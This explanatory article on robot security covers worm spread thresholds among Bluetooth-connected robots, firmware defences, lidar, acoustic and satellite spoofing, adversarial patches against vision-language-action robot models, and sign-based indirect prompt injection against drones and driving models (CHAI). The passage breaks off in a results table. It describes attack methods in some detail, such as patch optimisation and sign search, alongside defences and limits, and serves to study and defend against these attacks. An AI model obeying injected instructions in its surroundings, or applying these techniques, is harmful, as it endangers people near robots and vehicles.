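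$$\frac{N}{A}\,\pi\left(\frac{r}{2}\right)^2 \approx 1.128 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \approx \frac{4.51\,A}{\pi r^2}$$

The 4.51 is also the average number of other devices within range of each one. This average has to be well above one for an outbreak to spread, because nearby robots share most of their neighbours. Many of the robots that a newly infected one can reach were already in range of the robot that infected it, so it has fewer new robots to infect.

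*Safeguarding the IoT from Malware Epidemics* (Zhaikhan, Kishk and colleagues, 2020) writes the same threshold as $1.44/r^2$ devices per unit area. It describes a network below this density as physically immune to epidemics, because any infection stays in a finite cluster however fast it spreads. The 1.44 is an approximation, and the paper cites proven lower and upper bounds of 0.768 and 3.37.

The range has a large effect, because it enters the formula as a square:

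| Radio range | Robots needed in 1 square kilometre | Robots needed in a warehouse of 100 m by 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | About 14,400 | About 144 |
| 20 m | About 3,600 | About 36 |
| 30 m | About 1,600 | About 16 |
| 50 m | About 570 | About 6 |

Given these numbers, a Bluetooth worm is unlikely to cross a whole city for now. DARKNAVY's researchers put sales of the G1 at more than 50,000. Scattering 50,000 of them at random over Paris, which covers about 105 square kilometres, would put about 480 in each square kilometre, less than a third of the density a worm with a 30-metre range needs. About 15,000 lamps, each with a range of 100 metres, would be enough for a worm to cross the same city.

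A warehouse with 16 robots, on the other hand, is quite ordinary. The same is true of a university laboratory or a trade fair.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula is for an endless plane, but a warehouse has edges, and only about a quarter of the area a robot's radio covers is inside the building when the robot is in a corner. With a range of 30 metres in a square warehouse 100 metres on a side, a randomly placed robot can reach on average about 21% of the others, compared with 28% if there were no edges. Each of the 16 robots would then have about 3.2 others in range on average, and it would take about 22 robots to bring that back to 4.5. With so few robots, the threshold isn't sharp, because the same 16 may happen to form one cluster on one day and four on another.

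Walls and metal shelves shorten the radio range. If they halve it, a worm needs four times as many robots to spread. A thick wall can also block the signal completely, splitting a building into two areas with separate thresholds.

Movement mostly helps a worm spread. Five robots are too few for a worm to spread across the warehouse at any one moment, but if each passes near the others during a shift, an infected one can reach them all by the end of it. Spread among moving robots depends on which ones meet and for how long. Two robots that walk past each other at 1 metre per second each are within 30 metres for at most 30 seconds, which would have been too short for Qu's takeover, which took about a minute. Robots that charge side by side all night leave plenty of time for infection. They also break the assumption of random positions, because they are clustered even when the rest of the building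 is empty.

People can also spread a worm by moving infected robots. A rented robot, or one infected at a repair shop, can carry the worm to another city without a chain of robots in between to pass it along.

Patches remove robots from the calculation, since a worm can't enter them or travel through them. If $N_c$ is the critical number and a building has $N$ robots, the share that needs a patch is

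$$p = 1 - \frac{N_c}{N}$$

With 40 robots in the warehouse and a critical number of 16, the owner has to patch 60% of them to get down to the threshold. The rest would still be vulnerable, but a worm would be less likely to reach most of them. This works only if the patched robots are spread at random, and a company tends to update either its whole fleet or none of it. If 60% of companies update, the country's average looks safe, but every robot in the other 40% of warehouses is still open to attack. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* also says that whether UniPwn could spread in practice depends on patching, configuration and operators' habits.

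Zhaikhan and colleagues propose another way to thin out the vulnerable devices. In networks whose machines are too simple to protect themselves, they would place guard devices around the site to check the code that nearby machines receive by radio. They prove that $3.65/r^2$ guards per unit area are enough to prevent an epidemic, however many other devices there are. For the warehouse, that means about 41 guards for 16 robots. The bound is conservative, and fewer guards could be enough if they had a longer range than the robots. Still, the method suits millions of cheap sensors better than a few dozen expensive robots, which have enough computing power to check messages themselves.

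### Breaking the chain

A worm needs every link in its chain, so a maker can stop it by breaking any one of them. The usual defences work at different points:

| Defence | What it prevents | UniPwn | UniBLEed's Bluetooth route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each robot | Using one robot's key on another | Would stop it | In place, but the cloud gave out the keys |
| Bluetooth set-up off by default | Reaching the next robot | Would stop it | Would stop it |
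| Checks on incoming text | Running the attacker's code | Would stop it | Would stop it |
| Signed firmware | Installing altered firmware | Would not stop it | Would not stop it |
| Secure boot | Surviving a restart | Could limit it | Could limit it |

If each robot has its own key, an attacker who takes one robot apart learns how to log in to that robot only. Spot already works this way. The keys also have to stay secret, and UniBLEed shows that this depends on the security of the maker's servers as much as on the robot's.

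The most direct repair for both flaws is to check incoming text, so that the robot treats a network name as a name, whatever characters it contains, and rejects one that is too long. This helps only against mistakes the maker has found. Running the set-up program without root access would limit the damage from those it has missed.

Signed firmware lets a robot confirm that an update comes from its maker. The maker holds a secret key $sk$, and every robot holds the matching public key $pk$. For a firmware file $f$, the maker calculates a short fingerprint $H(f)$ and a signature

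$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(H(f))$$

and the robot installs the file only if $s$ passes a test that uses $pk$ and the robot's own calculation of $H(f)$. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and the signature no longer fits.

The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so an attacker gains nothing by extracting it from a robot. The Hue lamps instead checked updates with a secret key that could also approve new ones, and every lamp contained a copy. Encrypting firmware doesn't replace signing it. Researchers had also broken Unitree's encryption years earlier, which helped Laflamme, as Paganini notes.

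Signature checks would not have stopped UniPwn or UniBLEed, because neither attack installs an update. Both make a genuine program on the robot run the attacker's commands, and that program's signature stays valid.

Secure boot applies the same check each time the robot starts. A small piece of code that nobody can change verifies the first program, which verifies the next one before running it, and so on up to the operating system and the robot's own software. If malicious code has altered a program, the robot doesn't run it and can restore a clean copy. Makris warned that an attacker could hide a program in the robot's start-up routine and block new firmware. Secure boot makes that much harder if it also checks start-up scripts and settings, which many systems leave unchecked because owners need to change them.

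The robot also has to reject old firmware versions. Otherwise, an attacker could install last year's firmware, which has a valid signature but still contains the flaw that the maker has since fixed.

Even perfect secure boot doesn't end an outbreak, because a robot that restarts clean still has the original flaw, and an infected robot at the next charging station can attack it again within minutes. To clear the infection from a building, the owner would have to turn off every robot, or at least its radios, and patch each one before turning it back on.

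Turning Bluetooth set-up off by default is the cheapest of these measures and works against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Owners need Bluetooth set-up for only a few minutes, to put the robot on Wi-Fi, so the maker could add a button that opens the connection and a timer that closes it. If a warehouse has 100 robots and each is open to set-up for five minutes a day, at random times, then on average about 0.35 are open at any moment, compared with the 16 that a worm needs. The drawbacks are that someone has to walk up to the robot to change its Wi-Fi password, and that the measure doesn't protect other connections, such as the network route in CVE-2026-76639.

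Updates cannot fix some flaws. DARKNAVY's researchers found that the G1's handheld remote control used an unencrypted radio link with very weak authentication, and they used it to take over a robot they had never touched. According to heise, Unitree replied that it could fix the flaw only in the next generation of hardware.

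## Attacks that feed false signals to sensors

Signal injection makes a sensor report a false measurement, which the robot's software then processes correctly. The attacker doesn't have to get a message or code into the software, as hijackers and worms do. Even a perfect perception model would produce a wrong result, unless another sensor contradicted the false measurement.

Yongdae Kim, a researcher at the South Korean university KAIST, attacked a medical device that delivers drugs in drops by shining a laser pointer at the sensor that measures the drops. The device either doubled the dose or cut it by 45%, according to The Register's *Want to bring down that pesky drone?* (2017).

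Some attackers imitate the signal a sensor is built to receive, such as a laser pulse or a satellite broadcast. Others use a signal the sensor should ignore, such as sound directed at a motion sensor. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* attributes these "out-of-band" attacks to imperfections in the sensor's hardware or in its connection to the processor.

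### Forging the echoes of a lidar

A lidar fires a short laser pulse and times its reflection. The distance to the object is

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $\Delta t$ is the time between firing and reception. The 2 is there because the light travels out and back. If an attacker's pulse replaces the genuine reflection and arrives 100 nanoseconds later, the measured point moves 15 metres further away. It moves only along the line of the beam, because the lidar already knows which way it was pointing.

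In the earliest attack, from 2015, a device recorded the lidar's pulses and sent them back. This took time, so false objects could only appear further away than the device. To put an obstacle right in front of a vehicle, the attacker has to predict the lidar's next pulse. A light detector picks up the beam as it sweeps past, electronics calculate where the lidar is in its scan, and a laser fires pulses timed to produce the chosen shape.

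An attacker can hide an object from a lidar without predicting when the lidar will fire. The attacker's laser fires more often than the lidar does, so a forged pulse interferes with every measurement at a random time. This scatters the object's points, and the detection software no longer finds a car or a person among them.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested these attacks on lidars dating from 2016 to 2021. From 2 to 10 metres away, they controlled 87% to 99% of the points in the affected part of a Velodyne VLP-16's view, enough to form the shape of a car, a person or a line of text. The VLP-16, which earlier researchers had mostly tested, was the only model on which the team could produce a chosen shape.

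Many newer lidars vary the time between pulses at random, and some send pulses in a distinctive pattern, called a fingerprint, and ignore echoes that don't match. Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other. They have very different effects on an attacker who wants to hide an object:

| Lidar | Protection | Points removed in the attacked area |
|---|---|---|
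| Velodyne VLP-16 | Neither | 78% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Neither | 72% |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 80% |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Random timing | 91% |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 25% |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprint | 2% |

The Helios did better than the other lidars with random timing mainly because it has an unusually tall field of view. In the middle of that field, where cars and people appear, the attack worked about as well as it did on the others.

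Random timing is more useful against false objects. In simulations based on these measurements, a false car fooled five detection models in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, and in 16% to 34% on average with it. But the protection depended heavily on the model's training data. The false car fooled one model every time when the team had trained it on the nuScenes dataset, but fooled the version from the self-driving system Apollo only 10% of the time.

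The simulations may also overstate the protection. The distance formula gives a shift of 3.75 metres for timing that varies by 25 nanoseconds, but Sato and colleagues list 7.5 metres for the lidar with that variation. Their figures for the other four lidars with random timing are also about twice what the formula gives.

### From the laboratory to a moving car

Before 2025, researchers had attacked lidars on moving vehicles only at speeds up to 5 km/h and distances up to 15 metres. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe a roadside device they built, which finds a lidar with an infrared camera and uses a motor to keep a set of lasers aimed at it. A person drove a car towards the device at up to 60 km/h on a closed road, and the device began its attack when the car was about 110 metres away.

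The aim was to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. With a Livox Horizon lidar on the car, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time while the car was 20 to 70 metres from the pedestrian. Braking from 60 km/h takes about 20 metres, so the pedestrian stayed hidden until it was too late to stop.

The team also devised an attack on lidars that fingerprint their pulses. It fires a laser faster but pauses while the lidar is scanning elsewhere, so that the laser can cool. In the laboratory, from 2 metres, it removed at least 96% of the points in the attacked area on two such lidars, including the XT32.

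Road results against the Hesai AT128, a lidar with fingerprinting, were more mixed. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian 100% of the time beyond 40 metres, 87% at 30 to 40 metres and 50% at 20 to 30 metres. Without an attack, the detection software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at 20 to 30 metres, so the attack seems to have made no difference at that range. The attack could still cause a crash, because a car that first detects someone at 30 metres has only 0.6 seconds to react before it must brake.

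A human drove the car in these tests, so the tests show what the lidar and the detection software missed but not what a self-driving car would have done. In a separate test, a small self-driving vehicle travelling at 5 km/h hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. The vehicle used a VLP-32c lidar, which has neither protection. At 15 km/h, the same vehicle stopped in front of a wall that didn't exist.

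Robots also use lidar to locate themselves. The software finds the position where each new scan best fits a map, so false points can pull the estimate away from the true position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents the first real-world attack of this kind on a lidar-equipped robot travelling a long distance. Early versions often failed in cities and indoors, where the robot had many real walls and objects to match against the map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate in such places by changing the false points over time. For a robot dog inspecting a factory, this attack is probably a more relevant threat than one that hides a pedestrian, because it can send the robot the wrong way with nobody else present.

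An attacker may be able to disrupt a lidar with radio interference instead of a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes how this interference disturbs the lidar's receiving circuit, monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts, even in products that have passed strict electromagnetic compatibility tests.

### How sound becomes false motion

The inertial measurement unit in a drone or a robot dog contains gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers. Each usually has a tiny mass on springs inside a chip. When the robot turns or speeds up, the mass shifts and the chip measures the shift. The mass has a natural frequency, and small pushes from sound close to that frequency can build up into a large vibration.

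The vibration is much faster than any movement of the robot and averages out to zero, so it ought to be easy to filter out. But the chip reads the mass's position only at fixed intervals, and this can make a fast vibration look slow, an effect called aliasing. It also makes wheels in films appear to turn slowly backwards. A vibration of frequency $f$, read $f_s$ times a second, appears to have the frequency

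$$f_{\text{seen}} = |f - N f_s|$$

where $N$ is the whole number that makes the result smallest. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chip takes 100 readings a second. A vibration of 101 cycles a second then looks like a movement of 1 cycle a second. At exactly 100 cycles, every reading catches the mass at the same point of its swing, and the chip reports a constant rotation or acceleration that isn't happening.

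Software can't easily remove a false reading once it has been taken, because it looks like ordinary motion. A filter in the circuit can remove the false signal before then, if the designer included one that can handle the extra vibration.

Son, Shin and colleagues first used sound to bring down a drone in 2015, as they reported in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*. They tested 15 types of gyroscope from four makers, and seven gave false readings, according to Discover's *Sound Can Knock Drones Out of the Air*. A drone flying in a test chamber quickly fell to the ground. The team had attached the speaker to the drone, so the often-repeated range of 40 metres is an estimate for a 140-decibel source.

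Sound in the open loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so if those 140 decibels are measured a metre from the speaker, about 108 remain at 40 metres. Doubling the range therefore takes four times the power. According to The Register, Yongdae Kim acknowledges that a sturdy housing around the gyroscope makes the attack much harder and that very loud sound becomes more trouble than it is worth.

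Two years later, Trippel and colleagues showed in *WALNUT* (2017) that sound could control a sensor's readings as well as disrupt them. They tested 20 accelerometer models at close range with ordinary speakers, and could bias the readings of 75% of them and produce readings of their choice in 65%. With a five-dollar speaker, they added false steps to a fitness tracker. They also played music on a phone to steer a toy car that was controlled by tilting the phone.

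The effect of a false motion reading depends on the machine. In *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues exposed a drone and a wheeled rover to the same false readings. The drone crashed, but the rover kept going because it doesn't need a tilt reading to stay upright.

None of these experiments used a legged robot. A robot dog would probably behave more like the drone, because its walking policy relies on the inertial unit, and Shi and colleagues made walking controllers fail with small disturbances that included false sensor readings. The closest ground machine is the hoverboard in the demonstration videos of the 2017 project *Sonic Gun to Smart Devices*. A hoverboard also has to balance, but it has no legs to catch itself with, so the videos don't show how well a robot dog would recover.

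### Dragging a satellite position away

A satellite receiver calculates its position from small differences in the arrival times of signals from several satellites. An attacker who transmits imitation signals with slightly different timings can make it calculate the wrong position. The genuine signals are easy to overpower because they reach the ground with roughly $10^{-16}$ watts, and most civilian receivers can't check where a signal came from.

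KAIST System Security Lab distinguishes "hard" from "soft" takeover. In a hard takeover, the drone's perceived position jumps, and the drone may notice and switch to a fail-safe mode. In a soft takeover, the attacker first transmits imitations that match the genuine signals, then makes them slightly stronger so that the receiver follows them. The attacker then changes their timing slowly enough to look like movement.

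If a robot rejects any satellite position more than 5 metres from its predicted position, it will reject a sudden false jump of 30 metres. But it will accept a false drift of 0.5 metres a second, because it bases each prediction on the last position it accepted. After a minute of drift, its estimated position is wrong by 30 metres.

Kim and colleagues found it harder to deceive a vehicle with false GPS signals than published accounts suggest. They tried it on a real vehicle outdoors, using a low-power transmitter that reached at most 15 metres, and at first the vehicle's calculated position didn't change. The team imitated only the American GPS satellites, but the vehicle's receiver also used others, and its software relied on the motion sensors when they disagreed with the receiver. The attack worked only after the team fitted a GPS-only receiver and gave the satellite data more weight.

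### When combining sensors helps

The standard answer to a lying sensor is to combine it with others, known as sensor fusion. In a simple version, a robot estimates its position as a weighted average:

$$\hat{x} = w\,x_{\text{sat}} + (1-w)\,x_{\text{lidar}}, \qquad w = \frac{1/\sigma_{\text{sat}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{sat}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{lidar}}^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is each sensor's typical error, so the more precise sensor gets more weight. If the typical error is 1 metre for the satellite position and 0.5 metres for the lidar position, $w$ is 0.2. An attacker who shifts the satellite position by 10 metres moves the estimate by only 2 metres.

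If the robot then enters an open field, the lidar has little to match and its typical error grows to 2 metres. The satellite weight rises to 0.8, and the same forged signal moves the estimate by 8 metres. The formula gives the satellite reading more weight because the lidar has become less certain, and it can't detect that the satellite reading is false.

*Drift with the Devil* (Shen et al., 2020) tested an attack on Apollo's position software that exploits moments when the other sensors temporarily lose influence over the position estimate. The attacker adds a small, constant error to the car's satellite position and waits for the car to start following it, a sign that such a moment has begun. The attacker then increases the error quickly. This moves the estimate so far that the software treats the correct lidar readings as faulty and rejects them. The attack succeeded at least 97% of the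 time in taking a car off the road and 91.3% of the time in putting it into oncoming traffic.

The team tested the attack on six sets of sensor data recorded on real drives and did not transmit a false signal to a moving car. An attacker would also need to follow the car closely enough to see it drift within its lane. Still, the result shows that sensor fusion can fail when only one sensor is under attack, and that the attack doesn't require a flaw in the lidar.

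*Security of Sensor Fusion models under Sensor Physical Attacks* (2024) traces the problem to an assumption that sensor data may be inaccurate but not malicious. Random errors partly cancel out when averaged, but an attacker's errors don't because they are all in the same direction.

Choosing between sensors can work better than averaging them. The drone software that Kim and colleagues studied runs a separate position estimate for each of up to three gyroscopes and uses the one that best fits the other measurements. When the team corrupted one or two gyroscopes, the drone showed an error of about 20 degrees and then recovered. It lost control only when all three were corrupted. Different gyroscope models respond to different tones, so an attacker would have to play several tones at once, and these can interfere with each other.

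### How hard the attacks are

Kim and colleagues reported ten attacks to the developers of three widely used open-source control programs for drones and rovers. Some developers replied that recent hardware and well-tuned filters would defeat the attacks, while others said sensor attacks were the hardware makers' responsibility. The team's failure in six of its first twelve attempts to reproduce known attacks partly supported the first reply.

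The team then wrote a program that repeats each attack in simulation under different conditions and records which ones the attack needs. An attack needed 4.4 conditions on average, such as a certain sensor, software version or flight mode, and the original papers often left some out. Once the team met the conditions and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 worked. The researchers also checked 30,059 log files from real users and concluded that 57% of users, on average, were vulnerable.

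The 57% figure seems to leave out attacks that never worked on a given program, either ArduPilot or PX4. An attacker who knew nothing about the target would make it crash in 21% of cases with ArduPilot and 25.5% with PX4. One who could inspect the target first and choose the best attack would succeed in 75% of cases with ArduPilot and 77% with PX4. Only 101 of the logs came from ArduPilot, and the collection goes back to 2016, so many logs may come from older versions of the software.

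Half of the twelve attacks were "worst-case" versions that nobody had carried out, such as corrupting every motion sensor on a drone at once. Among the logged ArduPilot vehicles, the sound attack that researchers had demonstrated could crash none, while the worst-case version could crash 64%.

The published experiments likewise vary in how close they come to a real attack:

| Experiment | Distance and equipment | Result | Target |
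|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, false points | 2 to 10 m; timed laser | 87% to 99% of points | VLP-16 on its own |
| Sato and colleagues, hidden pedestrian | Aimed from up to 110 m; tracking lasers | At least 96%, with the car 20 to 70 m from the pedestrian | Lidar on a car with a human driver |
| Sato and colleagues, hidden car | Vehicle starts 40 m away; tracking lasers | A collision at 5 km/h; no success rate given | Vehicle driving itself |
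| Son and colleagues | Speaker fixed to the drone | 7 of 15 gyroscope types; a drone fell | Bare sensors and a flying drone |
| *WALNUT* | Close range; ordinary speakers | 65% of 20 models controlled | Bare sensors and consumer gadgets |
| Kim and colleagues, satellite position | Up to 15 m; low-power transmitter | Failed, then worked after changes | Real vehicle |
| Shen and colleagues | No transmitter | At least 97% and 91.3% | Recorded driving data |

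The range of lidar attacks rose from 1 metre in 2015 to 110 metres in 2025, which supports the expectation that attacks will occur in the field. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their device on public roads, although they call it costly. The expertise required is a reason for doubt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues note in *PhyFuzz* that finding sensor flaws has so far taken experts and a lot of trial and error, but they want to automate the search, which would help attackers as well as manufacturers. As of August 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on a humanoid robot.

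Satellite navigation is the best test of the dispute because attacks on it have long occurred outside the laboratory. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, reported in September 2024 that false satellite signals were affecting about 1,500 flights a day, up from about 300 in January. That spring, the airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month after interference forced two of its aircraft to turn back.

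This shows that some sensor attacks happen outside the laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence that lidar and sound attacks do. One transmitter can affect every satellite navigation receiver for many kilometres around without being aimed, and armed forces have a strong reason to run such transmitters because they disrupt enemy drones and missiles. A lidar attacker has to keep a laser on one small moving sensor, and sound fades quickly with distance. Large-scale interference also mostly blocks or shifts the positions that receivers calculate across a region, which is easier than steering one chosen machine.

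The risk to a robot depends on where it works. An outdoor mower that relies on satellites to stay inside a garden could already be affected by false signals broadcast in a conflict that doesn't involve its owner. Those signals wouldn't affect a warehouse robot that doesn't use satellites, and an attacker would have to bring equipment close to it to deceive its sensors.

### Defences and what they cost

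Surve and colleagues write that several sensor attacks, including lidar spoofing, already have concrete countermeasures. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) is less optimistic and reports that existing measures against lidar jamming don't prevent serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian. Both can be right, since each countermeasure stops some attacks and leaves others:

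| Defence | What it helps against | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random pulse timing | False lidar objects | Common in newer lidars; doesn't stop an attacker from hiding objects |
| Pulse fingerprints | Hidden lidar objects | More laser power or a shorter range |
| Shielding | Magnetic and radio interference | Traps heat; can't cover a lidar's window |
| Fibre-optic gyroscopes | Sound | Higher price |
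| Several satellite antennas | False satellite signals | Extra hardware |
| Checks against physics | Sudden false changes | False alarms; misses slow changes |

A stronger fingerprint requires the lidar to send more pulses per measurement. Doubling the number of pulses at the same strength doubles the laser's power, which may harm people's eyes. The maker can weaken each pulse to keep the laser safe, but this reduces the lidar's range. Attackers don't have to keep their own lasers within eye-safety limits.

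Digital signatures help less with satellite signals than with remote-control commands. Europe's Galileo system can authenticate its navigation messages, but Kim and colleagues cite work by Motallebighomi and colleagues in which attackers deceived receivers without changing those messages. A receiver calculates its position from both the content of a signal and its arrival time, so a genuine message with the wrong delay is enough to deceive it.

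Fail-safe software can worsen an attack. In simulated sound attacks, ArduPilot misclassified the false readings as strong vibration of the drone's body and switched to a mode designed for mechanical faults, and the drone crashed after about 90 seconds. With that mode off, it stayed in the air for about 140 seconds. In a mechanical fault, the other sensors and the cause of the problem behave differently than in a sound attack.

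Detecting that an attacker is hiding objects from a lidar is easier than recovering the objects, because the scattered points look nothing like a normal scene. Sato and colleagues suggest that a vehicle slow down when it detects such an attack, which is a sensible default for a car but has the same drawback as a watchdog under jamming. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* proposes recovering the scene from the full light signal that the lidar receives, before the lidar reduces it to points. This requires the lidar to handle far more data.

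Checks that sensor readings are physically possible can use the sensors a robot already has. If a robot dog with a top speed of 3 metres per second appears to move 2 metres in a tenth of a second, the sensor data is wrong. Nagata and colleagues compare the lidar position with one calculated from the robot's motion sensors alone, and report that this accurately detects their own attack and reduces the resulting error.

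The comparison is limited because motion sensors drift. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes a position error of 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The comparison has to tolerate errors of that size, or it will raise false alarms. An attacker who shifts the measured position by 2 centimetres a second stays within the tolerance at 10 seconds, and over shorter periods the shift is hard to distinguish from ordinary lidar noise. After five minutes, the robot is 6 metres off course. To detect this, the robot has to check its position occasionally against something the attacker doesn't control, such as a marker at a known place that its camera can recognise.

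## Attacks that make a robot misread what it sees or hears

With an adversarial input, unlike a forged lidar echo, the robot's sensors work correctly but its model misinterprets the data. A better sensor may even help the attacker by capturing the misleading object more clearly.

An attacker can mislead the model in two ways. One is to use a computer to search for a pattern that disrupts the model but means nothing to a person. The other is to put readable words or audible speech in the robot's surroundings and rely on the model to treat them as an instruction. A guard can read a false sign and take it down, but can't easily tell a harmful pattern from an ordinary poster.

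### How an attacker optimises a patch

A patch is a printed pattern, usually square, that covers a small part of the camera's view. To design one against a vision-language-action model, the attacker typically needs a copy of the model and a collection of camera images. Let $f(x)$ be the movement the model outputs for an image $x$ and the user's instruction, and let $x \oplus \delta$ be the same image with the patch $\delta$ in it. The attacker looks for

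$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \operatorname*{average}_{x}\ \big\| f(x \oplus \delta) - f(x) \big\|$$

which is the pattern that changes the robot's movement most, averaged over many images. The search starts from random colours. For each dot, the computer calculates whether a little more or less red, green or blue would push the movement further from the correct one. It adjusts all the dots slightly and repeats. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, optimised a patch of 50 by 50 dots this way, which meant adjusting 7,500 colour values 8,000 times.

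The averaging matters because the attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will see. Attackers also rotate the patch and vary its brightness during the search so that the printed version still works from other angles and in other light. To cause a specific movement rather than any wrong one, the attacker minimises the distance between the model's output and that movement.

### The first patches against robot models

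Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) carried out the first major study of such patches in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They attacked OpenVLA, an openly available model that controls a robot arm. At each step, the model outputs three numbers for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Each of the first six takes one of 256 evenly spaced values.

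The usual attack on image classifiers is less useful against OpenVLA. Any wrong answer from a classifier is a failure, but if OpenVLA picks the value next to the correct one, the arm moves almost exactly as it should. Wang and colleagues therefore optimised the patch in one of their attacks to make the model pick the permitted value furthest from the correct one.

In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the tasks without a patch, 28.3% with a square of random noise and up to 100% with an optimised patch. On a real UR10e arm, the attack succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials. The patch also got past most of the four existing defences tested.

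Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had been trained on images of only a few kinds of robot, from a narrow range of camera positions, and had become sensitive to anything shaped like those robots. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) supports this suspicion. It finds that the model's vision component extracts strong robot-like features from the part of the image containing the patch. The effect resembles adding a second, "phantom" robot to the scene, even though the attacker optimised the patch only to cause wrong movements.

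### Printed patches on real arms

Later patches worked better outside simulation. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), OpenVLA controlled a ROKAE industrial arm, and an 18 cm patch stood in the workspace. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. The set-up favoured the attacker because a rigid stand kept the patch roughly facing a single overhead camera.

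*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses patches that look like ordinary pictures, because people notice a square of coloured noise. Each patch is meant to push the robot towards a movement the attacker chose whenever the patch is in view. The attacker can design it with access to the model itself, or by submitting images and instructions and seeing only the resulting movements.

Making a robot do a different task is harder than making it fail. As the robot's arm starts to follow the attacker's plan, it reaches positions that the attacker's recorded images don't cover, and the patch stops working. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*. They ran the robot with an unfinished patch, found where the robot stopped making progress towards the attacker's goal, and improved the patch for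 that stage.

They then printed a patch, put it on a wall near a small SO-101 arm and told the arm to pick up a toy bee. In 8 of 15 trials, it picked up a watch instead. An older method succeeded in 4 of 15. With so few trials, two equally good methods would differ by that much about a quarter of the time, so the real-robot test doesn't show that the new method is better, though the simulations give stronger evidence that it is. The physical test does show that a picture on a wall can determine which object an arm picks up.

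Each redirecting patch works for only one pair of tasks, and rewording the user's instruction can make it less effective. In simulation, rewording cut one patch's success rate at redirecting the robot from 72.8% to 19.6%.

### Patches on models the attacker has not seen

An attacker often won't have the victim's exact model. *One Patch, Many Policies* has the strongest results on this problem so far. It optimised a patch 25 cm across on one model, FastWAM, and tried it unchanged on four others in LIBERO. The patch lay on the table beneath an object the robot had to handle.

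| Model | Success with no patch | With a random patch | With the optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to design the patch) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% |

The random patch, which serves as a control, accounts for about a quarter of the fall in success on π0, so a robot can do worse merely because something colourful is lying under the object. The rest of the fall comes from optimising the patch.

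The patch's effect also depends on its position. With the patch in the middle of the table, π0 succeeded in 50% of runs. In tasks with two objects, only 10 of 300 runs succeeded when the patch was under the second object. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker can therefore choose which object the robot mishandles by moving the same patch across the table. These results are from simulation, although printed patches also disrupted a real robot.

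*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested transfer by using its patch on a physical robot without access to the robot's model. Every attempted task failed, including in three trials with the patch in different places, but that is too few trials to estimate a success rate. According to the paper, transfer should be harder in the real world, where clutter, motion blur and distorted perspective make the images more varied.

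Attacks that redirect a robot to a different task have so far transferred poorly between models. Ye and colleagues' patches worked at most 12% of the time on a variant of the model they were designed for. A robot can fail at a task in many more ways than it can complete a different one, so a small difference between models can spoil the attack.

Attackers may not need much transfer, though, because many robot developers start from a public model and train it further for their own tasks. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistity* treats this as the realistic threat, since a patch designed on the public model can also work on the models trained from it.

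### Signs that a robot takes for instructions

A vision-language model converts the picture and the user's words into the same kind of internal representation before it answers. It therefore processes words in the picture together with the words the user typed, and nothing reliably marks which words came from someone authorized to give it instructions. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this weakness "indirect prompt injection".

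Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), developed a systematic way to attack drones and vehicles using signs with words on them. Their attacker can't inspect the target model's internals, but can send it images and knows the standing instructions its developer gave it. A second language model proposes short phrases for a sign, tries each on a set of images and uses the results to suggest better ones. A search program then tests combinations of phrase and colours and keeps the sign that makes the target model give the attacker's chosen answer on the most images.

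The team tested GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 on three simulated or recorded tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a drone had to find a particular police car, and a driving system had to decide what to do at a crossing with pedestrians on it. The team also printed signs for a small robotic car with an obstacle in front of it. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's answer. For the first three tasks, it covers only images that the team had not used to design the sign.

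| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
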